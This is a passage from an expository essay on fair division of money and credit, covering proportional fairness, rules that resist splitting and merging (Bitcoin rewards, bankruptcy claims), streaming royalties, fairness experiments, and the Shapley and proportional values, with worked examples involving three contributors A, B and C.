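The price of fairness also depends on the scale of the payoffs, even though the proportionally fair division doesn't. Paying F 40 and G 80 loses 28% of the largest total if F's payoff is the square root of its payment and G's is its payment in dollars. If we rescale each payoff to have a maximum of 1, the same payments lose only 0.5%. A group should therefore worry about a high price of fairness only if its members' payoffs can be meaningfully added, as machine hours or years of life can. In such cases,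 a scale-invariant rule may be the wrong choice.

### Why the price is zero for a fixed sum of money

The net payoffs of A, B and C add up to 60 under any rule that pays out the whole budget, so the price of fairness is zero.

Side payments can also remove the loss in the total that a fair split would otherwise cause. If an hour on the machine is worth a dollar to whoever uses it, A can run the long job every week and pay B enough of the 100 dollars that both do better than under the rota. Bertsimas and colleagues say in the 2012 paper that their trade-off concerns cases where such payments aren't feasible, as with donated kidneys. A group that can pay its members should first choose the plan with the largest total after costs, then decide how to divide it.

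A fair split achieves the largest total only if no money is lost in paying it out. D and E share 100, and only E pays tax. They could keep all 100 by paying E no more than 20, but the Nash solution leaves them with 90 between them, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with 87 and the egalitarian solution with 80. The budget must also be independent of the split, which it isn't if people work less when the rule gives them less reason to work.

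### Splitting rules and the groups that form

A splitting rule can also raise total costs by influencing who teams up with whom. Suppose four commuters each pay 100 for a taxi alone, and a taxi takes at most two people. The second and third can share a ride for 100. The first and second can share one for 110, as can the third and fourth, and no other pair saves anything. If partners split the cost equally, the second and third will ride together for 50 each and the first and fourth will ride alone for 100 each, for a total of 300. Pairing the first with the second and the third with the fourth would cost only 220, but the second and third would then pay 55 each and would leave to ride together.

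The equal split prevents the cheaper arrangement here. If the first and fourth commuters each paid 65 and their partners each paid 45, everyone would do better than before and the middle pair would have no reason to leave. The proportionally fair rule doesn't allow these payments because it splits the savings equally.

Chau and Elbassioni studied how much extra a stable grouping can cost when groups have at most K members. A grouping is stable if no set of people could form their own group and all pay less. They divided the total cost of the most expensive stable grouping by the cost of the cheapest grouping, a ratio that would be about 1.36 for the commuters. For any rule whose payments exactly cover the cost, the ratio grows no faster than K. If members split the cost equally, or in proportion to what each would pay alone, it grows only as fast as log K. For the Nash and egalitarian solutions,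 they proved that it grows no faster than √K × log K.

If the maximum group size rose from 4 to 64, log K would triple, √K × log K would grow twelvefold and K would grow sixteenfold. These figures suggest a disadvantage to splitting savings equally but don't establish one, because √K × log K is only an upper limit. The Nash solution may do as well as the simpler rules, and even if it doesn't, the difference could be small for groups that fit in a taxi.

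## Paying in proportion to contribution

A group can also reward contribution without working out a surplus at all. It measures what each person put in and divides the whole budget in the same ratio:

paymentᵢ = budget × contributionᵢ / total contribution.

Paying in proportion to accepted output gives A, B and C 60, 36 and 24, the same payments that failed the unweighted percentage test. Paying in proportion to cost gives them 20, 60 and 40. Everyone then gets back twice what they spent, but A nets only 10 and would do better working alone for 15.

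The table puts these payments beside two proportionally fair divisions, neither of which counts A's fallback payoff.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Proportional fairness, output weights | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| Proportional fairness, equal weights | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| In proportion to cost | 20 | 60 | 40 |

A's payment falls by 20 between the top two rows because the group repays costs before dividing the surplus. People who disagree about that step disagree about whether the whole group should bear the cost of expensive work or only the person who does it. A loses another 10 in the next row, where the dispute is whether higher output deserves a larger share of the surplus. The bottom row raises the question of whether a person who spends more should earn a larger profit. An investor would say yes, because the money put at risk is the contribution.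 That argument is weaker if B spent 30 only because B worked slowly.

A group that wants to pay by cost can keep A by counting the income A gives up as a cost. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, describe profit sharing this way, measuring each person's contribution by their opportunity cost. Here the opportunity costs are 25, 30 and 20, and the payments become 40, 48 and 32. Each person gets 60% more than they gave up, and the rule keeps everyone as long as the budget exceeds the total opportunity cost of 75.

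### Splitting and merging

The best argument for the proportional rule is that contributors can't increase their total payment by registering as several people or by combining to register as one. If A registers as two contributors with 25% of the output each, each receives 30, and A still gets 60 in total.

This matters a great deal for Bitcoin, where anyone can create as many accounts as they like. Miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and whoever solves it first receives a fixed reward, so a miner's expected reward is proportional to the computing power they supply. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which other rules would do as well. They proved that the proportional rule is the only one with these properties, assuming that miners care only about their expected reward:

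- No reward is negative, and the rewards always add up to the full amount.
- Rewards depend on computing power and not on names.
- No miner gains by splitting their power among several accounts.
- No group can merge, share its reward in proportion to power, and leave every member better off.

A, B and C illustrate the proof. Suppose ten people each supply a tenth of the output. They are all alike, so each must get 12. Now suppose A replaces five of them. If A received more than 60, those five could all have gained by merging. If A received less than 60, A would gain by posing as five people. A must therefore get 60, leaving 60 for the other five, who are still alike and so get 12 each. The same argument applies when B replaces three of the remaining people and C replaces two, so the payments must be 60, 36 and 24.

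Other rules let people gain by splitting or by merging. Paying in proportion to the square of output would give A 78.9, B 28.4 and C 12.6. Nobody would gain by splitting, but B and C could raise their joint payment from 41.1 to 60 by merging. Paying in proportion to the square root of output would give A 49.9, which A could raise to 60.2 by registering as two people, each with half the output.

Chen and colleagues also allowed the payer to hold back some of the money. With a slightly stronger condition on merging, the only rules that meet the conditions divide the amount paid out in proportion to contribution, and that amount never falls when total contributions rise.

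The result changes if one winner takes the whole reward and people dislike risk. Suppose two miners each have a 5% chance of winning 120 and value money at its square root, as F did. On that scale, each miner's chance is worth 0.55. If they merge and share any winnings, each has a 10% chance of 60, which is worth 0.77. Chen and colleagues proved that when miners are averse to risk, the only lottery of this kind that resists both splitting and merging is one that never pays anyone. In 2019 the largest mining pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's computing power, and they take the popularity of pools as strong evidence that most miners are averse to risk.

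Paying every miner a fixed amount removes the problem. The network can estimate each miner's computing power by counting their solutions to easier puzzles, then divide the reward in proportion. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (2025) proposes such a scheme, in which blocks record partial work. Its advantage over ordinary reward splitting is largest when an attacker has well under half of the computing power, and disappears as the attacker's share approaches half.

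When there are several teams, proportional pay inside each team may still leave contributors an incentive to split into several identities. In *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (2025), contributors form pools and share each pool's reward by stake. Suppose two pools each receive 100, and their members hold 12 and 10 units in total. Someone with 6 units in the larger pool gets 50. If they move one unit to the smaller pool under another name, both pools have 11 units and their two identities together get 54.5. The gain comes from moving to a less crowded pool, so a payer who sets a fixed prize for each team may bring back this incentive.

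### An older result about claims

Economists reached a similar theorem decades earlier by studying claims problems, such as bankruptcies, where the money can't cover all the claims. Ju and colleagues trace the theorem to O'Neill, who showed in 1982 that only the proportional rule meets five conditions. The rule must pay out the whole sum, ignore claimants' names and respond smoothly to changes in claims. It must also prevent anyone from gaining by merging or splitting claims, and removing a person whose claim is zero must not change what anyone else gets.

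Later authors needed fewer assumptions. Chun (1988) showed that the condition about zero claims was redundant, and his result also covers sums larger than the total of the claims. De Frutos (1999) replaced the conditions on names and smoothness with the requirement that no award be negative. Ju and colleagues showed that it is enough to rule out merging by pairs and splitting in two when there are at least three potential claimants.

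They also studied transfers of claims within a fixed group, where other rules besides the proportional one also make such transfers unprofitable. Repaying costs and splitting the rest equally gives B and C 90 between them, however they divide their combined cost of 50, so neither would gain by moving costs onto the other's account and sharing the money afterwards. The same is true of dividing the whole budget equally.

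Both of these rivals violate a further condition, that a person with a claim of zero receives nothing. Suppose a fourth person joins A, B and C, does no work and has no costs. With equal weights and no fallbacks, the proportionally fair payments become 25, 45, 35 and 15. The newcomer gets 15 for being a member, whereas a proportional rule would pay them nothing.

The equal-weight criterion therefore gives each person the same weight, while the proportional rule gives each unit of contribution the same weight. Strangers online can't apply the equal-weight criterion because nobody knows how many people are taking part. Three colleagues who meet every day do know, so the theorems give them much less reason to choose proportional pay.

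### When the budget doesn't cover the costs

Methods for solving claims problems can also be used to share a loss. Suppose A, B and C have already spent 10, 30 and 20, a total of 60, and the client pays only 48. If we treat their costs as claims, there are three well-known ways to divide the 48.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Equal awards | 10 | 19 | 19 |
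| Equal losses | 6 | 26 | 16 |

Maimonides's equal awards rule pays everyone the same amount, but never more than their claim. An equal split of 48 would give everyone 16, but A claims only 10, so B and C share the other 38. Under equal losses, which Thomson (2014) also traces to Maimonides in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, everyone loses the same amount, here 4, except that no award can fall below zero. Under the proportional rule, everyone loses 20% of what they spent.

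Dagan and Volij treated the problem as one of bargaining, which can lead to either equal awards or the proportional rule. In the example with an estate of 100, equal awards is proportionally fair if the weights are equal, because switching to the proportional payments would change the three payments by −20%, +26% and −16%, which sum to about −9%. If the claims are the weights, the proportional payments are proportionally fair instead. The choice depends on whether the group gives equal weight to each person or to each dollar of cost.

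The proportional rule again has the advantage of resisting manipulation by splitting or merging claims. Under equal awards, B could split the claim of 30 into two claims of 15 and collect 25.3 instead of 19. Thomson notes that equal awards resists merging but not splitting. Equal losses has the opposite weakness. If A and C merged their claims here, they would together receive 24 instead of 22, because they would bear one share of the loss instead of two.

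The proportional rule also gives the same payments whether the group divides the 48 or the shortfall of 12. Dividing the shortfall in proportion to cost gives losses of 2, 6 and 4, which leave payments of 8, 24 and 16. If the group applied equal awards to the shortfall, everyone would lose 4, which is the equal-losses division. Anyone who prefers equal awards therefore has to explain why equality should apply to the payments and not to the losses. One good reason is hardship, since equal awards makes the smallest payments as large as the claims allow. But a small claim doesn't always belong to a poor person. Here, A has the smallest claim and the best earnings outside the group.

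### What one number leaves out

Paying in proportion to output ignores costs. With a budget of 120, this only makes B's and C's net payoffs small. With a budget of 90, A, B and C would get 45, 27 and 18, so B would lose 3, C would lose 2, and both would refuse to start. The group needs only 75 to cover all costs and A's fallback payoff. With equal weights, proportional fairness would pay them 30, 35 and 25, leaving each person 5 better off than without an agreement. B and C gain from pay by output only if the budget is above 100, so a group that insists on it may turn down worthwhile jobs.

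A group can use several measures of contribution at once. Ju and colleagues extended their theorem to this case. They showed that any rule that resists merging and splitting, pays out the whole budget and never pays a negative amount must divide the budget into one part per measure and share each part in proportion to that measure. The size of each part may depend on the budget and the group's totals, but not on who contributed what.

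If fallbacks are zero, proportional fairness with output weights is one of these rules, since it splits 60 of the budget in proportion to cost and the other 60 in proportion to output. It therefore resists both merging and splitting, provided the group can check costs and outputs. Bankruptcy law is similar in that bondholders are paid before stockholders, and creditors of the same rank share in proportion to their claims.

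Adding measures doesn't help when the work has no natural measure. Suppose A writes a program, C tests it, and the client would pay nothing for an untested program. Splitting the payment by lines of code would give C nothing. Splitting it by hours would give C two thirds if A spent 10 hours and C spent 20. Both counts are accurate, but neither measures how much of the client's payment is due to A. The Shapley value is a different rule, based on what each person adds to the group.

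### Streaming royalties

In music streaming, payments can depend heavily on the choice of measure, even when the counts are exact. Under the *pro rata* method, a service pools the subscription money and pays artists in proportion to their total streams. Under the *user-centric* method, it divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played.

In an example that ignores the service's own share, two subscribers each pay 10 a month. One plays a pop singer 90 times, and the other plays a cellist 10 times.

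| Method | Singer | Cellist |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 18 | 2 |
| User-centric | 10 | 10 |

Under pro rata payment, the cellist's only listener pays 10, and 8 of that goes to a singer the listener never played. Defenders of the method can answer that the singer was streamed nine times as much as the cellist. They count every stream equally, while defenders of the user-centric method count every subscriber's money equally.

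We can't settle this dispute by asking which method resists splitting, because both do. A singer who released songs under two names would earn the same total as under one. If we treat each subscriber's streams as a separate measure, both methods belong to the family that Ju and colleagues describe. They differ only in that the user-centric method sets aside an equal amount of money for each subscriber's streams, while pro rata sets aside an amount proportional to the number of streams.

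The theorems assume that the payer measures contributions correctly, but streams are easy to fake. Suppose a fraudster pays 10 for a third subscription and plays their own track 900 times. The pool is now 30, and the track has 900 of the 1,000 streams, so pro rata payment gives the fraudster 27. Under the user-centric method, the fraudster gets back at most 10.

The user-centric method is also odd in that a subscriber who plays one song in a month sends the whole 10 to one artist, as much as the singer earns from 90 plays. Neither method accounts for what the music cost to make, so a cellist who hired an orchestra earns no more for the same plays than one who recorded alone.

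### What people think is fair

In the parable of the workers in the vineyard, which Cox and Stoddard use as an example, labourers who did more work object when others receive the same pay. Experiments suggest that many people share this objection but disagree on how to measure work. Cox and Stoddard cite a 2007 study by Cappelen and colleagues as evidence that several ideals of fairness coexist when people share a surplus they produced.

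Falvey, Lane and Luckraz (2022), in *On a Mechanism that Improves Efficiency and Reduces Inequality*, tested how people allocate money when some can contribute more than others. The three members of each group started every round with unequal numbers of tokens, either 12, 8 and 4 or 14, 8 and 2. Each member put some tokens into a common fund, and the experimenters multiplied its value by a factor between 1.2 and 2.2. Each member then divided a third of the fund between the other two and could keep none of it. Of the 324 participants, at two universities in China, 252 used this method for ten rounds, making 2,520 allocations.

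Suppose the member with 12 tokens gives 6 and the member with 4 gives all 4. Paying by amount would give the poorer member 40% of the amount the third member divides. Paying by the fraction of tokens given would raise this to 67%, because the richer member gave half of their tokens and the poorer member gave all of theirs.

| | In proportion to amount given | In proportion to fraction given |
|---|---|---|
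| Allocations that match exactly | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| Allocations within 5 percentage points | 28.8% | 40.6% |

About 77% of allocations gave the member with fewer tokens more than payment by amount would have. In an earlier experiment with equal endowments, where the two rules give the same result, 70.6% of allocations were within 5 points of proportional pay. People seem to like proportional pay much better when everyone has had the same chance to contribute.

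Their views also shifted with their position. Falvey and colleagues estimated how strongly allocations responded to each measure. Among members who had the most tokens in a round, the coefficients were 0.50 for the amount and 0.41 for the fraction. Among those with the fewest, they were 0.11 and 0.90, and the 0.11 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Members favoured the standard that suited people in their position, even though the computer reassigned positions at random every round and an allocation couldn't affect the allocator's own earnings in that round. A group may therefore benefit from choosing its measure of contribution before anyone knows who will score highest.

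Luck and choice also affect what people consider fair. Falvey and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Cappelen and colleagues let people take risks and then redistribute the gains and losses. The most common view, held by 40%, was that gains and losses should stand if everyone had the same opportunities. Most participants favoured some redistribution, but only 30% of those who did wanted to remove every inequality. Most of the others wanted to even out differences in luck among people who had taken risks.

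These studies provide only indirect evidence about A, B and C. In the experiment by Falvey and colleagues, each token a member gave was both their cost and their contribution to output, so the allocations can't show whether people would repay B's high cost first. Cost and contribution differ in Cox and Stoddard's groups with unequal productivity, but paying by the fraction given there amounts to paying by cost, and a productive member earns nothing extra for the higher output.

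Paying people according to the fraction of their tokens they give would be a poor choice among strangers, since one person could gain by posing as several. Suppose four people each have 10 tokens and give them all, so that each receives a quarter of the fund. If one of them posed as two people with 5 tokens each, there would be five members who had given everything, and the impostor would collect two fifths.

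## Paying by marginal contribution: the Shapley value

Paying by measured contribution fails when one person's work is worthless without another's, as with the programmer and the tester. The Shapley value avoids this problem by measuring each person's effect on the group's revenue instead of their separate output. Each person receives the average amount that revenue rises when they join, across every order in which the group could be assembled. Whichever of the programmer and the tester joins second raises revenue from nothing to the full payment. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the payment.

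Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected worth to a group formed at random. To compute it for A, B and C, we need what every possible group could earn. The solo figures below are the same as before, and the figures for pairs are new assumptions.

| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
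|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25 | 10 | 10 | 63 | 51 | 30 | 120 |

Three people can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25 | 38 | 57 |
| A, C, B | 25 | 69 | 26 |
| B, A, C | 53 | 10 | 57 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 41 | 69 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 54 | 36 | 30 |

Paying in proportion to output gave 60, 36 and 24. C gets more under the Shapley value because revenue would fall from 120 to 63 without C, even though C supplies only 20% of the output.

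The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives a formula that avoids listing the orders:

paymentᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)].

The sum covers every group S that includes person i, s is the number of people in S, and v(S) is what S can earn. The factor in front is the probability that i's arrival completes exactly that group. With three people, the factor is 1/3 for i alone, 1/3 for all three people, and 1/6 for each of the two pairs that include i.

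### Four axioms

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *From Points to Coalitions*, use the Shapley value to price the data that people supply for training a machine-learning model. They list four axioms behind it, which for a payment amount to the following:

- *Full distribution*: the payments add up to what the whole group earns.
- *Symmetry*: two people who add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
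- *Null player*: a person who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: if a group does two jobs, each person's payment for both together is the sum of their payments for each.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and the example shows why. A and B earn a total of 35 if they work separately and 63 if they work together, so their partnership adds 28. The partnership of A and C adds 16, and that of B and C adds 10. The solo earnings and the three partnerships account for 99 of the 120, and the other 21 is earned only when all three work together.

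We can treat the 28 as a separate job that pays 28 to any group containing both A and B and nothing to any other group. C adds nothing to it, so C gets nothing. A and B are interchangeable, so they get 14 each. By the same reasoning, we split every piece equally among the people it requires, and by additivity, each person's payment is the sum of their shares.

| Source of revenue | Amount | A | B | C |
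|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 45 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B together | 28 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| A and C together | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B and C together | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All three together | 21 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 120 | 54 | 36 | 30 |

This argument relies heavily on additivity, the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a principle of fairness. If a group gets the same result whether it splits two fees separately or together, that is convenient, but different results aren't obviously unfair. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that neither additivity nor the null player axiom is needed. Full distribution and symmetry are enough if we add *strong monotonicity*, which requires that a person's payment not fall when circumstances change so that they add at least as much as before to every group.

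Young's proof uses only part of this condition, namely that a person's payment depends only on what that person adds to each group. Proportional fairness violates this part. Suppose C has a separate contract that pays 12 to any group C belongs to, including C alone, and costs nothing to carry out. The contract doesn't change what A and B add to any group, so the Shapley value gives all 12 to C. Under proportional fairness with equal weights, C's fallback payoff rises from 0 to only 2, because the rest of the 12 covers the loss C would make alone. The payments become 43.3, 48.3 and 40.3, so A and B each receive 3.3 more because of a contract they had no part in.

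The null player axiom marks another difference. The Shapley value would pay nothing to the idle newcomer who received 15 under equal-weight proportional fairness.

### Revenue before or after costs

Payments of 54, 36 and 30 leave B with only 6 after costs. Subtracting its members' costs from each group's revenue before calculating the Shapley value doesn't change the payments. By additivity, this lowers B's payoff by exactly 30, and a payment that covers B's cost adds the 30 back.

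The payments do change if people can refuse to work at a loss. B alone would spend 30 to earn 10, so B would refuse and get zero instead of losing 20. C alone would also refuse, and so would B and C as a pair. After costs, A alone is then worth 15, A and B are worth 23, A and C are worth 21, and all three are worth 60. The Shapley value of this game gives A, B and C net payoffs of 32.3, 14.3 and 13.3.

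| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of revenue | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Shapley value of revenue after costs, where people may stay idle | 42.3 | 44.3 | 33.3 |
| Proportional fairness, equal weights, with A's fallback | 40 | 45 | 35 |

Switching from one game to the other reduces A's payment by 11.7. Then switching from the Shapley value to proportional fairness reduces it by only another 2.3. So a group that argues about which rule is fairer before agreeing on what its subgroups are worth may be arguing about the choice that affects payments less.

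The case for the second game is that the first one counts against B a loss that B would never make. In two of the six orders B joins first, adding 10 in revenue at a cost of 30, and nobody would start the job that way. Someone who prefers the first game can answer, as a defender of proportional pay would, that B's high cost is B's own responsibility.

Once costs are accounted for, the two rules differ only in how they split the gains from cooperation. Both first give A the 15 that A could net alone, which leaves 45. Proportional fairness splits the 45 equally among all three. The Shapley value splits the 8 that A and B could gain without C equally between A and B, and the 6 that A and C could gain without B equally between A and C. It then splits the remaining 31 equally among all three. If no pair could gain anything by cooperating, the two rules would give identical payments.

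*A Dual Model of Cooperative Value* (Feldman, 2002) describes a negotiation procedure from Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that also connects the two rules. A member picked at random proposes a division. If anyone rejects it, the talks usually continue, but the proposer risks having to leave with nothing. When members can pay one another in money, the outcome is the Shapley value. When only the whole group can produce anything, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as that risk becomes small.

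### What each rule needs to know

For n people, proportional fairness uses 2n + 1 numbers, which are the budget and each person's cost and fallback payoff. The Shapley value of revenue uses the revenue of every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Both rules use seven numbers for three people. For ten people, proportional fairness uses 21 and the Shapley value uses 1,023. For twenty people, the counts are 41 and more than a million.

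Computers can cope with this by sampling. Bei and colleagues show that when each participant's value rises at a constant or falling rate with the resources they get, averaging over a manageable number of random orders gives a close estimate with high probability. For training data the difficulty is greater, because finding out what a group of examples is worth means training a model on them. Xiao and colleagues therefore sort the examples into clusters, estimate the Shapley value of each cluster from random orders, and divide the credit again inside it. They report valuing data up to 100 times faster than other methods. (Suppliers who know they will be paid this way may also change what data they offer.)

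But if A and B have never worked without C, sampling can't show what they would have earned as a pair. Somebody has to guess, and the guess affects everyone's payment. If A and B persuaded the group that they could earn 75 as a pair instead of 63, each would receive 2 more and C would receive 4 less. C could dispute the figure but could hardly check it. Model training is unusual because a contributor can be left out and the result measured, though this costs money.

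### When a subgroup would do better alone

Knowing what each subgroup could earn is useful even to people who dislike the Shapley value, because it shows whether a division is in the *core*. A division is in the core if no group of members could earn more on their own than the division pays them. Dividing the money among A, B and C in proportion to cost gives a division outside the core, because A gets 20 but could earn 25 alone.

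In the example, the Shapley payments are in the core. A and B together receive 90 and could earn 63 on their own, A and C receive 84 and could earn 51, and B and C receive 66 and could earn 30. The Shapley payments are always in the core in a *convex* game, where a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. A, for instance, adds 25 alone, 53 to B, 41 to C and 90 to B and C together. In a convex game, paying each person what they add when people join in a given order produces a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions over all orders, and any average of divisions in the core is also in the core.

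Proportional fairness guarantees each person at least their fallback payoff, but it doesn't guarantee a pair what they could earn together. If A and B could earn 90 without C, the proportionally fair payments would still be 40, 45 and 35, so A and B would receive only 85 between them and would have a reason to leave. The Shapley value of revenue would change to 58.5, 40.5 and 21, which is in the core. A group that prefers proportional fairness can instead treat the 90 as a minimum for the pair, just as it might treat an outside offer as a minimum for one person. Maximising the product of gains under that condition gives 42.5, 47.5 and 30.

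The Shapley value can fail this test too. In one of Shapley's examples, some people own a left glove and others a right glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. If there are two left gloves and one right glove, the owner of the right glove gets two-thirds of the dollar and the others get one-sixth each. The owner of the right glove and one owner of a left glove therefore receive five-sixths of a dollar together, though they could sell a pair for a dollar without the third person. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the owner of the right glove. If an owner of a left glove received even a cent, the other two would get less than a dollar and could do better by leaving.

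The same numbers apply to a programmer who can choose between two equally good testers. The core pays the testers nothing because either can replace the other. That seems harsh, and Shapley thinks it reasonable to give the larger side some credit for its bargaining power, since its members can collude. With six left gloves and five right ones, for example, the left-hand owners could withdraw two gloves and make theirs the scarce kind. Unlike proportional pay, the Shapley value can also reward contributors for merging. If the two testers agreed to bargain as one person, their joint payment would rise from 33 cents to 50.

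In some games no division is in the core. If any two of three people could earn the full 120, each pair would have to receive at least 120, which requires a budget of 180. The Shapley value still exists and pays each person 40, but any two of them would then receive 80 together and could earn 120 by leaving. Conditions similar to the core protect groups of people who share a public budget.

### Land and labour

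Shapley also worked out the payments when people supply different kinds of input, such as when a landlord owns a field and the others have only their labour. The landlord is equally likely to join in any position, so the landlord's payment is the average of the crops that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all the labourers could bring in.

If nine labourers each add 10 to the crop, the Shapley value gives the landlord 45 of the total 90 and each labourer 5. In a competitive market, where wages equal what the last labourer adds, each labourer would get 10 and the landlord nothing. If any one labourer could bring in the whole crop of 90 alone, the Shapley value would give the landlord 81 and each labourer 1, while the competitive wage would be zero.

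In another version everybody owns some land and supplies some labour, and small plots are less efficient than one large field. When each person is small compared with the whole, Shapley found that person i's share is approximately

A × (i's share of the land) + (1 − A) × (i's share of the labour).

Here A is a number between 0 and 1, not the contributor. It is the average crop as labour rises from nothing to its full amount, divided by the full crop. If the crop is proportional to the square root of the labour, A is 2/3, so someone with 1% of the land and 10% of the labour gets about 4% of the crop. If one labourer can produce nearly as much as all of them together, A is close to 1 and almost all of the crop goes to the landowners.

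Suppose a group splits its budget into parts and divides each part by a different measure of contribution, such as hours or equipment. Ju and colleagues' theorem doesn't determine how large each part should be, but in Shapley's model the technology does. A group that can estimate how its revenue would change with less of each input could use this to decide how much weight to give each measure, without estimating what every subgroup would earn.

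### Ratios instead of differences

Feldman objects to the landlord getting 50% when each labourer adds the same amount, because he finds it implausible that one monopolist and a crowd of small players have equal total bargaining power. He instead proposes the *proportional value*, which Ortmann (2000) also derived in *The proportional value for positive cooperative games*. When two people cooperate, it divides their earnings in proportion to what each could earn alone, so A and B would split their 63 in the ratio 25:10, into 45 and 18.

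For larger groups, the rule extends this by requiring that any two members gain by the same proportion from each other's presence. In the example, the proportional value pays A 68.8, B 28.3 and C 22.9. Without B, A would share 51 with C and receive 36.4, so B's arrival multiplies A's payment by 1.89. Without A, B would share 30 with C and receive 15, so A's arrival also multiplies B's payment by 1.89. The Shapley value instead makes the absolute gains equal. A's payment rises by 21 when B joins, from 33 to 54, and B's rises by 21 when A joins, from 15 to 36.

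| Rule, applied to revenue | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Proportional value | 68.8 | 28.3 | 22.9 |

Despite its name, the proportional value is further from proportional fairness than the Shapley value. It compares what people bring to each other in percentage terms, so it magnifies early advantages. B would receive 28.3 after spending 30, so B would refuse to take part. Subtracting costs first makes this worse, because B and C are then worth nothing alone or as a pair. Feldman shows that in such cases their shares shrink to zero, so A would keep all 60 of the net payoff.

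In Feldman's version of the negotiation model, people who expect larger payoffs also get more chances to propose. That may describe how some groups behave, but it is a poor argument for paying A more, because it justifies A's high payment by A's expectation of a high payment. One practical merit of the rule is that its payments are in the core of every convex game where each group can earn something.

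Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, use ratios differently. Several organisations pool data to train a model, and each receives a version of the model as its reward, with the quality depending on its contribution. For every order of joining, the rule records the percentage by which a newcomer improves the model, counting zero for whoever comes first, and then averages. The largest contributor gets the full model. Everyone else gets a model whose quality is the full quality times

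(own score / largest score)^ρ,

where ρ runs from 0, which gives everybody the full model, to 1, which makes the differences as large as the scores.

Scoring A, B and C in this way gives 2.57, 1.04 and 0.81. At ρ = 1, A would get the full model, B one worth 40% of it and C one worth 31%. These rewards needn't add up to a fixed total, because a model can be copied for free, so the rule doesn't determine how to split a fixed budget. Scaling the scores to split 120 would give payments of 69.8, 28.2 and 22, close to the proportional value.

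Filter and colleagues argue that raising a weak model's accuracy from 10% to 20% matters more than raising a strong one's from 90% to 92%, and that the ordinary Shapley value would reward the second improvement more. The second claim is wrong, because the Shapley value is based on differences and 10 points is more than 2. Comparing 10% to 20% with 60% to 75% would support their point, since ratios favour the first improvement and differences favour the second. Their theorem is more useful than their example. It shows that the ratio rule satisfies the same fairness conditions as the earlier rule based on differences. Those conditions are therefore too weak to single out one rule for rewards that can be copied, whereas the four axioms do single out one rule for dividing a sum of money.

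### When people can't transfer value

The Shapley value assumes that the group can divide its earnings freely. That assumption fails in the research funding example, because a successful project can't transfer any of its social value to another. Bei and colleagues compare five divisions of the 200,000 dollars. Funding is in thousands of dollars and total value in thousands of units.

| Rule | Proposal 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total value |
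|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value per dollar | 10 | 3.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 764 |
| Max-min fairness | 8.9 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 44.3 | 88.6 | 444 |
| In proportion to value per dollar | 104.7 | 32.5 | 31.4 | 20.9 | 10.5 | 1,247 |
| Largest total | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,310 |
| Shapley value fairness | 61.9 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 947 |

The equal split is also the proportionally fair division, because proportional fairness ignores the scale on which each proposal produces value. Funding in proportion to value per dollar gives the best proposal more than the 100,000 dollars it can use.

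Here the worth of a group of proposals is the most value it could produce with the whole budget. The five Shapley values are 856.7, 166.7, 156.7, 90 and 40, which add up to 1,310, the largest total value the budget can produce. For each proposal to produce its Shapley value, they would need 85.7, 53.8, 52.2, 45 and 40 thousand dollars, or about 277 thousand in all. The agency has only 200 thousand, so it gives each proposal enough to produce the same fraction of its Shapley value, about 72%. Bei and colleagues call this approach *Shapley value fairness*. Proposals 2 and 3 are almost equally productive and get almost the same funding, whereas maximizing total value would fund one in full and the other not at all.

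How small can that fraction be? Suppose the proposals arrive in random order and the agency divides the whole budget afresh after each arrival, always maximising total value. A newcomer adds at most the value it produces with the money it gets on arrival. The newcomer in position j is equally likely to be any of the j proposals present, so on average it gets 1/j of the budget. Over all arrivals these shares add up to

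1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is at most ln n + 1. Dividing every share by this sum makes them fit the budget. If value rises with funding at a constant or falling rate, each proposal keeps at least the same fraction of its Shapley value.

No rule can guarantee a substantially better fraction. Suppose every proposal is vastly more productive than the next. The one ranked i-th adds nearly its full value if it arrives before all the better ones, which has probability 1/i, and almost nothing otherwise. It therefore needs about 1/i of the budget to match its Shapley value, and these shares add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the budget. The resulting worst-case factor is Θ(ln n), meaning that it grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of n. The guarantee is 44% for five proposals and 19% for a hundred.

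Real proposals are unlikely to differ that much. If value rises in a straight line with funding and the best proposal is at most three times as productive as the worst, Bei and colleagues' bound guarantees at least 48% of the Shapley value, however many proposals there are. The method still depends on the agency's estimates of social value, and overstating a proposal's value raises its funding. It also makes sense only if the values have a common unit.

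### Paying publishers for facts

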